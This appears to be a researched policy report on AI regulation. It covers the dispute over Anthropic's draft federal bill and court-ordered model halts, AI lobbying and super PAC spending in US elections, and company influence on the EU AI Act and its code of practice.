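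Cimino replied that Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He said the law should guard against abuse of a power as large as halting a model, though the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz answered that workplace accidents are ordinary in scale, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that under workplace law, the government can get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. Federal mine inspectors can also order miners out of a dangerous mine on their own authority, which gives the FRONTIER approach a precedent in American law.

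Calvin also objected that the draft would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. He thought this, combined with the demanding federal test, would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than it is today.

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He also said that the draft already let states keep their laws on children, whistleblowers and liability, and that Anthropic would revise it to let them set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model. This doesn't fully answer Calvin, because a state could require a developer to be able to shut down a model but still couldn't order the developer to do it.

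Mowshowitz found this reply better than a full defence of the clause, but still unacceptable. He wrote that the draft was not the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had set as its condition.

Charlie Bullock objected to the self-certified evaluators, predicting that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had made the same criticism of Illinois's audits in July. Cimino's idea of letting states set the standards would help in theory, but Bullock doubts that any state government has the expertise to run such a technical programme. A developer with evaluators in several states would also face the differing rules that preemption was supposed to remove.

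Critics also called the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion too high. Cimino answered that Anthropic had taken it directly from California law, that companies would remain liable for smaller harms, and that it was probably time to reconsider the number. The FRONTIER Act uses the same scale for its emergency orders, so a model that might kill 40 people would not meet the test for blocking in either bill.

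Pointing out that the threshold comes from California is a weak defence, because the two federal bills use it for a different purpose. SB 53 uses it to determine which risks a developer has to plan for and report on, while the federal bills use it to determine when the government may step in. Setting it too high in the federal bills therefore leaves officials unable to stop a danger they can see. Mowshowitz accepts that the old threshold was a compromise with industry, but argues that the Hugging Face incident has since strengthened safety advocates' bargaining position.

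Hashim thought the draft's rigidity was indefensible. Under it, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe, and the states could not fill the gap, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. He noted that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems might be fully capable of developing their successors within a year. Anthropic's draft corresponds to the permanent ceiling that never changes in the example at the start of this section, the only federal option there that does worse than leaving the states alone. Cimino suggested that later proposals would address some of the draft's other problems.

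### Why Anthropic might fear an official's discretion

Hashim thinks the draft came from a company that had been harmed by a capricious government and wanted to protect itself. He quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about the government failing to enforce rules against everyone.

The company had a recent reason for this fear. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock says the order in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. He called the order unprecedented, and so does *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* by Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser. Bullock would not say whether the order was wise, but he criticised the government for improvising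 with powers that Congress had written for other purposes and for giving the company no due process.

Anthropic could have asked for protection from that kind of order without sending every case to a court first. The FRONTIER Act already offered some protection, since an official who wanted to stop a model over an imminent catastrophe would have to follow the bill's procedure and give reasons. That requirement might not prevent an order based on other grounds, such as ordinary export control.

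### Amodei's account

Amodei discussed the draft in the 7 December post in which he also defended Anthropic's record in California. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he called the document short of a formal bill and said his staff wrote it because some congressional offices had asked for legislative language. He said he had not read it, the team had gone beyond its task, and Anthropic had made mistakes. He also conceded that the draft's preemption was too broad.

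This is plausible, and it makes the draft poor evidence of what Amodei personally wants. The draft is better evidence of what Anthropic would have accepted, because the offices that received it had no way of knowing that he hadn't read it. In October Cimino had called it a translation of the company's published ideas and had not mentioned anybody exceeding instructions. In 2024, by his own account, Amodei spent hours a day for several weeks studying one state's bill, whereas this draft could have overridden the laws of every state.

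He continued to defend the courts, arguing that officials who must justify their decisions become stricter than those with free discretion.

Court review can make an agency stricter, as Amodei says, and American car safety is a good example. In 1981, the Reagan administration scrapped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. Insurance companies sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not given adequate reasons for dropping the rule. The Department of Transportation issued a new one the following year.

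The insurers won because the law let outsiders challenge a decision to do *less*. Under Anthropic's draft, a case reaches a judge only if Commerce files a petition, so a Commerce Secretary who ignores an evaluator's warning never has to justify that in court. This is a real danger, since Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety. To fix this, Anthropic would have to let someone else sue when Commerce does nothing, or require Commerce to explain each refusal to act. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. Under it, the Secretary "may" issue an order, and has to tell Congress about the orders issued but not about the warnings ignored.

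The airbag case also shows that a court can overturn an agency's decision after the agency has acted. The justices used the standard that the FRONTIER Act sets for final orders, under which a court cancels a decision that is arbitrary or unlawful. So Amodei's argument supports requiring written reasons and later review, but not making officials ask a court's permission first. The FRONTIER Act already included written reasons and later review three months before his company's draft leaked.

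The order against Fable 5 is the closest thing to a test of how officials use free discretion over a frontier model. If they erred, it was by acting too harshly and too fast. One case is weak evidence of how they would behave over ten years, but it gives little reason to think that discretion makes them lenient.

The risk of abuse is the better argument for involving a court early. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary with a grudge could stop a company's best model on a "preliminary determination", and no court could intervene before a final order, except on constitutional claims. The company could get a hearing, but the Secretary would choose the officer who held it. In August, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $178 million a day. If half of that came from one model, a 45-day order would cost the company about $4 billion, and the Secretary could let the order lapse without defending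 it in court.

Mowshowitz also takes the risk of abuse seriously, especially the abuse of threats. Unlike either bill, his proposal would give the government a formal power to take a model down immediately and let the company quickly challenge the order in court. If a judge had to hear the challenge within five days, for example, a baseless order would cost Anthropic about $450 million instead of $4 billion.

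### The draft beside Anthropic's public framework

Cimino said Anthropic would update the draft to match the intentions of its public framework, in effect admitting that the two differed. Anthropic had published the framework in June, four months before the leak. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was then fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to go public, while Congress negotiated over preemption largely without it.

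The framework is stricter than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Its lower computing threshold would cover more models, and its spending test would close the gap in the FRONTIER Act's two higher tiers. Its penalties, tied to global revenue, could also be much larger. The FRONTIER Act's fine of $1 million a day would take nearly two years to reach 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

The framework and the draft differ most on blocking dangerous models. The framework called for legal authority to stop them, which most readers would have taken to mean that an agency could stop one itself. Under the draft, the agency could only ask a judge to do so, and the judge would not have to defer to the agency's judgement. The draft also took away states' power to suspend a model, although the framework, according to Cimino, left states an important role in AI safety.

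Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law, partly because some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, were too new to turn into legal language. That can't explain the blocking clause, because the power to stop a dangerous model had been in the framework since June. Mowshowitz accepts that a company circulates what it is asking for rather than its ideal law. But he was worried that Anthropic had offered this text as a starting point as late as September, because a congressional office that used it as a template would have started bargaining from a weaker position than the bill already in the House.

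## Lobbying budgets and campaign money behind the talks

Anthropic could offer congressional offices a ready-made bill because it pays people who can write one and know whom to give it to. Negotiators seldom mention money when they discuss a clause, but it affects who gets a meeting and how well prepared they are. Companies and their executives can also fund a campaign to defeat a legislator, and a legislator who fears this may drop a clause without being asked.

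### What lobbying budgets buy

In many legislative offices, one or two aides cover technology along with several other subjects. A lobbyist who knows how a frontier developer works and brings replacement wording can save them days of work. According to Sludge (2026), academics told the Associated Press that AI lobbyists gain an edge over impartial policy groups by presenting their visits as education. These visits can be accurate but one-sided if, for example, an aide hears in detail why 72 hours is too short to investigate an incident but not what officials could do with an early report.

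Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counted 324 lobbyists working for six companies between April and June, about three for every five members of Congress. The table shows what those companies reported spending on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | about 24 | 26.3 | about 13 |
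| Alphabet (Google's parent) | about 15 | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | about 10 | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The 2025 figures come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, except Anthropic's, which comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project published the figures for the first quarter of 2026.

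Meta and Google also lobby on child safety, privacy and competition law, so their spending totals are a poor measure of their lobbying on AI safety bills. Anthropic's total is more informative. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and more than OpenAI, although it asks for regulation more often than OpenAI does. Companies lobby for laws as well as against them, so a budget doesn't show which side a company is on. The sums are also small for companies of this size.

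POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's method gives higher totals than Issue One's, so this figure isn't comparable with those in the table. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same months, the most of any large technology company.

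State lobbying costs much less. The San Francisco Public Press found in California's records that Anthropic spent $200,000 lobbying on SB 53, the bill it endorsed. Some of that may have gone to other bills, because companies in California list the bills they lobby on but not how much they spent on each.

### What the forms leave out

Federal forms have the same gap. Every quarter, a company reports its total lobbying spending, its lobbyists, the topics and bills they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. Axios reported from Anthropic's filing for the second quarter that the company lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury.

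The form doesn't require a company to name the legislators it met, say whether it supported a bill, or disclose the wording it asked for. Two companies that each spend $1 million, one to add audits to a bill and the other to remove them, can file forms that look identical. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying don't have to register, so a chief executive's talks with senators may go unreported.

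Totals for AI lobbying are also rough. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put Washington lobbyists' income from AI-related work at almost $130 million in 2025. The forms don't split fees by topic, so this total probably includes some income from work on other subjects.

### The political committees

Most campaign money goes through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising for or against candidates. They must name their donors and may not coordinate their advertising with a candidate. Each large AI network also includes a nonprofit that can campaign on issues without naming its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave such groups over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections.

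The first large network was Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks its election filings, lists $50 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network has one super PAC to support Democrats (Think Big), another to support Republicans (American Mission) and one added later for candidates who favour data centres. It wants a single federal framework that overrides stricter state rules.

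Public First formed a few months later to oppose it, and also has one super PAC for each party. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit, Public First Action, $40 million in two gifts, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Meta funds its own committees, which concentrate on state elections, mostly in California.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
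|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | $80.8 million in filings | Over $80 million by June, by its own count | $65 million |
| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | $24.7 million by July | $1.9 million by June |

The Public First figures come from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and a July tally by Citation Needed. Meta's $65 million comes from the San Francisco Public Press, and the figure for Meta's spending comes from a public tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). The spending figure may be too low because committees working on state races often file their reports with the states.

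The table shows that Public First has raised about as much as Leading the Future has reported, so Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". However, that side also has Meta's money and most of the lobbying budgets.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the Leading the Future network had announced more than $140 million. That is much more than its filings show. The difference may include pledges and money held by its nonprofit. Even if the total were inflated, announcing it would help a committee that wants to make legislators nervous.

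Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built a large fund, used it to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules, and gave money to potential allies in both parties. The advertisements need not mention the industry. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one praising a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA" and another calling a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Voters would learn nothing about AI policy from either slogan, but politicians know who paid for the ads.

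### Advertising against the RAISE Act

The sponsor of New York's RAISE Act was the first bill sponsor to face this kind of campaign. While Governor Hochul was considering the bill in late 2025, the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads. It also texted New Yorkers to warn that the bill would destroy jobs and stifle innovation.

Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, told the San Francisco Public Press that he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. He joked that, judging by the messages, the bill would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

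The campaign doesn't seem to have turned the public against the bill, since polls showed 84% of New Yorkers supported it. It may still have influenced the governor's office, which had to consider how much more the same groups might spend in her re-election year.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. Think Big, a committee with tens of millions of dollars, released its first advertisement against him the week Hochul sent back her rewrite of the bill. Dayen reported that the advertisement attacked Bores for writing a bill that "hands AI to state regulators". Bores therefore had to negotiate over the bill while the committee was attacking him for it.

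This timing makes it unlikely that the advertisement was meant to win concessions from Bores. A threat encourages compromise only if compromising ends the threat, and Leading the Future kept attacking him for six months after he had accepted most of Hochul's changes. The campaign makes more sense as a warning to other legislators. In *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report that Bores said the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI, while Leading the Future said it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead.

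The network spent $8.2 million against Bores, nearly all of its reported spending against candidates in 2026. Public First's committees supported him, and the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race. That leaves about $13 million in AI money supporting Bores, more than was spent against him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million.

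Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Nobody can tell from one result whether the attacks caused his defeat. The field was crowded, and the money on his side may have offset much of the damage. He told the Intercept afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

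A legislator in another state can fear losing the way Bores did without knowing why he lost. Leading the Future has to rely mostly on that fear to influence legislators, because the $80.8 million in its filings would pay for fewer than ten campaigns of this size, and the United States has 535 members of Congress and more than 7,000 state legislators.

The warning seems to have been weaker than its backers hoped. A month after Bores lost, the Massachusetts Senate passed its evaluation requirement, and California's AB 1 and SB 27 followed in December. These bills don't rule out deterrence, because legislators who decide against writing a bill leave no record of it.

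The committees also became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, told him the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported won their primaries, but a committee can get a record like that by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway. In late October, Leading the Future still reported $34 million in cash across its network, which it could spend against other legislators.

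### Donations to Governor Hochul

Money spent on the RAISE Act went to a fundraiser for the governor as well as to super PACs. On 3 October 2025, while his bill awaited her decision, Bores co-hosted the event at a Manhattan restaurant. AI experts and software engineers attended, and it raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election.

The bill's opponents also raised money for Hochul. She travelled to San Francisco to seek donations, with help from the investor Ron Conway and from Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC. Conway had opposed the bill for months and had given $500,000 to Leading the Future's network. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Leading the Future also donated to her campaign, but doesn't give the amount.

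Hochul then proposed a text much closer to what Tech:NYC had asked for. If donations decided the matter, the opponents' money had more influence than the supporters' $250,000, but the total the opponents raised is not public. No public evidence shows that anyone discussed the bill at these events or that she promised anything in return. She also had other reasons to copy California's law, including the fear of losing AI business to other states. The donations are a reason for suspicion, but they would have been whichever side she favoured, because both sides raised money.

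### When executives and companies want different things

OpenAI welcomed the signed RAISE Act in December 2025. Money from OpenAI's president then helped pay for months of attacks on the act's author.

OpenAI has accurately described the gifts as the Brockmans' personal donations rather than its own, though the company and the committee both prefer federal rules. The distinction may not reassure a legislator who disappoints OpenAI's lobbyists, because the company's president can fund the next campaign whatever its policy team thinks. Even if OpenAI publicly supports a bill, legislators may fear what its president will do if they go further than it does.

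Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to Public First's network. Sledge reports that Anthropic also gave money to Public First Action, on condition that the group not spend it on elections.

The condition limits the group less than it seems to. Suppose a group has $20 million from Anthropic and $20 million from other donors, and wants to split the total evenly between elections and public education. It can spend Anthropic's gift on education and the other donors' money on elections. Without the gift, it would have only $20 million for both. Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Bores, according to Earle. The group could have followed Anthropic's condition exactly, and the gift could still have freed up other money for that $3 million.

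## Company influence on the EU AI Act and its code of practice

OpenAI was lobbying on the European Union's AI Act two years before it fought SB 1047. Companies in Brussels depend on meetings, position papers and friendly governments, because super PACs play no part there. The Act covers all kinds of AI, from software that sorts job applications to frontier models. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force on 1 August 2024.

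### How the EU writes a law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the 27 national governments, each draft their own amendments. Negotiators from the three institutions then agree on a single text in closed talks called *trilogues*.

The votes after a trilogue are usually a formality, so a company that wants a clause changed has to reach the negotiators before they agree on the text. When the EU amended the AI Act in 2026, the negotiators reached a deal on 6 May. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026), national ambassadors confirmed the deal a week later, and the Council promised to approve the text if Parliament adopted it. Parliament adopted it in June.

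The Council's voting rules make large countries especially useful allies for companies. Four governments can block most laws if they represent more than 35% of the EU's population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47%, so they need only one more government to block a bill. A company may therefore gain far more by persuading its home government than by persuading a single legislator.

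An EU regulation also generally stops national governments from adding stricter rules on the matters it covers, much as the federal law that AI companies want from Congress would stop states from doing so.

Companies had a second chance to bargain after the AI Act passed. The Act describes model developers' duties in general terms and leaves the details to a *code of practice*, which experts wrote later and developers may choose to sign.

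### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

The Commission's original proposal put strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and education. It was much less clear about general-purpose systems like OpenAI's GPT-3, which customers could use for harmless or high-risk tasks. During 2022, legislators considered treating such systems as high-risk in themselves.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 to object, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published it after TIME obtained documents about the lobbying through freedom of information requests. OpenAI had four main requests:

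- General-purpose systems should not count as high-risk by default.
- Legislators should drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if its output could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". OpenAI thought labelling rules were enough.
- Developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.
- Some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, should not count as high-risk.

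The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 largely met the first two requests. It put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category, "foundation models", with a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. It also left out the amendment on human-looking content. On the fourth request, Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

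The text Perrigo calls final was Parliament's position for the trilogue, and the negotiators later changed the rules for models. The match does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes, so the paper is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of what it achieved. Google and Microsoft had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes. OpenAI was also much less influential when it sent the paper, two months before it released ChatGPT.

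OpenAI said it had written the paper at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Leufer objected that the company was proud of its safety measures but resisted making them a legal minimum. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful models. The same month, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the warning.

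### Three governments change sides

By autumn 2023, the negotiators were making progress on duties for foundation models. But at a Council working group meeting on 9 November, some governments objected to regulating these models at all. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) reports that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

The objections came mainly from Germany, France and Italy. Taylor Wessing attributes their reversal to pressure from national AI companies, particularly Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, which feared excessive regulation. Mistral was well placed to make its case because one of its advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022.

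Ten days later, France, Germany and Italy had a joint paper calling for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of legal duties, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that there would be no sanctions at first. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reported the governments' argument that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. NetChoice made nearly the same argument against SB 1047 a year later.

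A practical weakness of the argument is that a small company building a product on someone else's model usually can't examine how the model was trained or fix a dangerous flaw in it. Only the developer can do that. Verfassungsblog (2023) called the proposal "regulation-washing" because nobody outside a company would check whether it kept its promises. It also reported that AI experts had sent the German government a letter of concern.

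On 9 December the negotiators agreed on two tiers of duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for severe risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, a power similar to one that Wiener cut from SB 53.

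The three governments thus lost on their main demand, because the duties are binding. A developer that breaks them risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's August 2026 revenue, the maximum would be almost $2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the Act kept the codes the governments wanted as a way for developers to show that they comply, and the threshold for the second tier was probably well above anything Mistral had trained by then.

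Less than three months later, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment in it, which made the case for protecting European challengers look weaker. Some members of Parliament complained that Mistral had appealed to European independence shortly before partnering with an American giant. The deal doesn't show that Microsoft was behind Mistral's lobbying, though both companies stood to gain from lighter duties on models.

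### Writing the code of practice

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and advocacy groups took part. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which campaigners considered an unfair advantage. The experts needed to know which measures developers could carry out, but with no critics in the room, a developer could also use a workshop to argue that a costly measure was impractical.

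The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks for signatories to consider. Under the final code, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more say over which of these they examine in depth.

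The experts also cut the number of commitments from 18 in the third draft to 12, partly by merging several rather than removing them. For example, protection for employees who raise concerns had been a separate commitment and became part of a broader one on risk management.

Pressure was strongest between the third draft and the final version. Technology companies called the code too burdensome and said it went beyond the Act, and in April the US government sent formal objections to the Commission and several national governments, as PYMNTS reported. The code was due in May but came out on 10 July. The timing makes it plausible that these objections softened the text, but nobody has publicly traced a specific cut to any of them.

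The final code was still stricter than SB 53 on some important points. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, to the AI Office within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer in the earlier example, which discovers a theft on 5 March, would have to report it by 10 March. SB 53 is stricter about publication. The code lets developers give their full safety frameworks to the AI Office and publish only a summary, and they must publish the summary only if this is needed to deal with the risks.

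The code also requires outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, unless a model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI and Google accepted this requirement a year before they opposed outside evaluations in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts rule is more demanding, but Google's complaint about missing test standards applies to the European rule too.

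### What a signature gives a company

The first 26 signatories of the code of practice included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). A later European Commission list has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, and shows that xAI signed only one chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

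Developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, other developers must demonstrate compliance "through other means", so they have to design their own measures and persuade the AI Office that these are good enough. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

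If signing the code lowered a company's chance of a $2 billion fine by one percentage point a year, signing would be worth about $20 million a year. But signing doesn't guarantee protection. A signatory that ignores its commitments can still face a fine, and the AI Office can use those commitments to judge its conduct.

Signing the code is therefore poor evidence that a company likes the Act. Companies signed after the Act had passed, when refusing would not have exempted them from it. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. Mistral agreed to sign in July 2025, the same month its chief executive joined an appeal for a two-year pause in the Act. An American company that endorses a bill, by contrast, is trying to affect whether it passes and gets no legal benefit from the endorsement.

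Refusing to sign the code is more informative than signing it, because the company gives up the benefits of signing. When Meta refused, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta also had reason to be wary because, under the safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models are expected to keep monitoring and fixing them after release, which is harder with open models such as Meta's. Meta was also about to ask the EU to pause the whole Act.

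xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the ones on transparency and copyright. The company said it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but considered other parts of the rules harmful to innovation and the copyright provisions an overreach. It still has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties in some other way. Its choice is awkward for anyone who assumes that companies mainly resist safety rules, since the safety chapter is by far the longest. Copyright rules may simply have worried xAI more, because a commitment about how it collects training data could cost it money at once or help someone suing it.

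### The campaign for a delay

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The rules for high-risk uses were due to take effect in August 2026. The technical standards that would help companies follow those rules were late, which gave critics of the Act a good argument for postponing it.

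Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa, BNP Paribas and Siemens Energy also backed the appeal that Mistral joined, according to PYMNTS. The Commission at first publicly refused to delay the Act. It changed its position after intense lobbying by businesses and perceived pressure from the Trump administration, according to Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package*. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, a package of changes to the AI Act and to privacy and data laws.

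*How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the proposal with companies' written requests. Two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, had asked for at least 12 months between the publication of the standards and the start of the rules. Meta wanted a pause in implementation and enforcement. Under the Act, a company can decide that its product is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk field, but it has to list the product in a public register so that outsiders can see the decision. Dot Europe, another trade association, wanted to end that duty, and DigitalEurope wanted to abolish registration altogether.

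European manufacturers complained instead about overlapping rules. The heads of SAP and Siemens were among those who asked for industrial AI to be free of them, heise online's *Wake-up call from industry* reported. Germany's TÜV association, which represents product testers, replied that common rules across different products were the core of the Act. Its members may earn money from testing under those rules, so it too may have had a commercial interest.

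| Request | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start the high-risk rules at least 12 months after the standards are ready | Start them once the standards are ready, or by December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products | Start them on those last dates, whether or not the standards are ready |
| Pause the whole Act | Not included | Not included |
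| Stop registering products that companies judge not to be high-risk | Included | Duty kept |
| Free industrial AI from overlapping rules | No exemption for machinery | Machinery follows its own safety law, to which the Commission can add AI requirements |

The high-risk rules for most uses will now start in December 2027, 16 months later than planned, whether or not the standards are ready. The associations got a long delay but not the open-ended one they had asked for. Under DigitalEurope's formula, if the standards didn't appear until June 2028, the rules wouldn't start until at least June 2029. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the switch to fixed dates as one of the main compromises of the trilogue.

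The Commission's November proposal gave the associations what they wanted on the register, but Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists a registration requirement in the adopted law. Judging the lobbying by the proposal alone would therefore overestimate its success. The campaigners' comparison dates from January, so it could not take this into account.

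Parliament approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). They came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline for high-risk rules (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Some of the changes made the Act stricter. The EU banned AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and cut the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

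Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry found the wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were more cosmetic than real and that Brussels had only gained time. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) had warned in February that a quick deal on the delay would push real reform into a later review of EU digital law. That review gives companies another chance to ask for what the omnibus left out.

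The omnibus did not delay the duties that matter most to frontier developers. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as planned (Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026)). It can demand information, evaluate a model and have it withdrawn from the market. Unlike the US Commerce Department under Anthropic's draft bill, it can order a withdrawal without a court's permission, although the developer can challenge the decision in court afterwards.

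### Bargaining over enforcement

The AI Office has strong powers but may not be able to use them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that the Office's safety unit had only about 40 people and that the Hugging Face hack fell into a legal grey area because the Act generally exempts tests before a model's release. Axel Voss, a German member of Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was not at the level he would like.

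By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed afterwards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations, fines and market withdrawals where necessary. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked for staff and tools to check those declarations.

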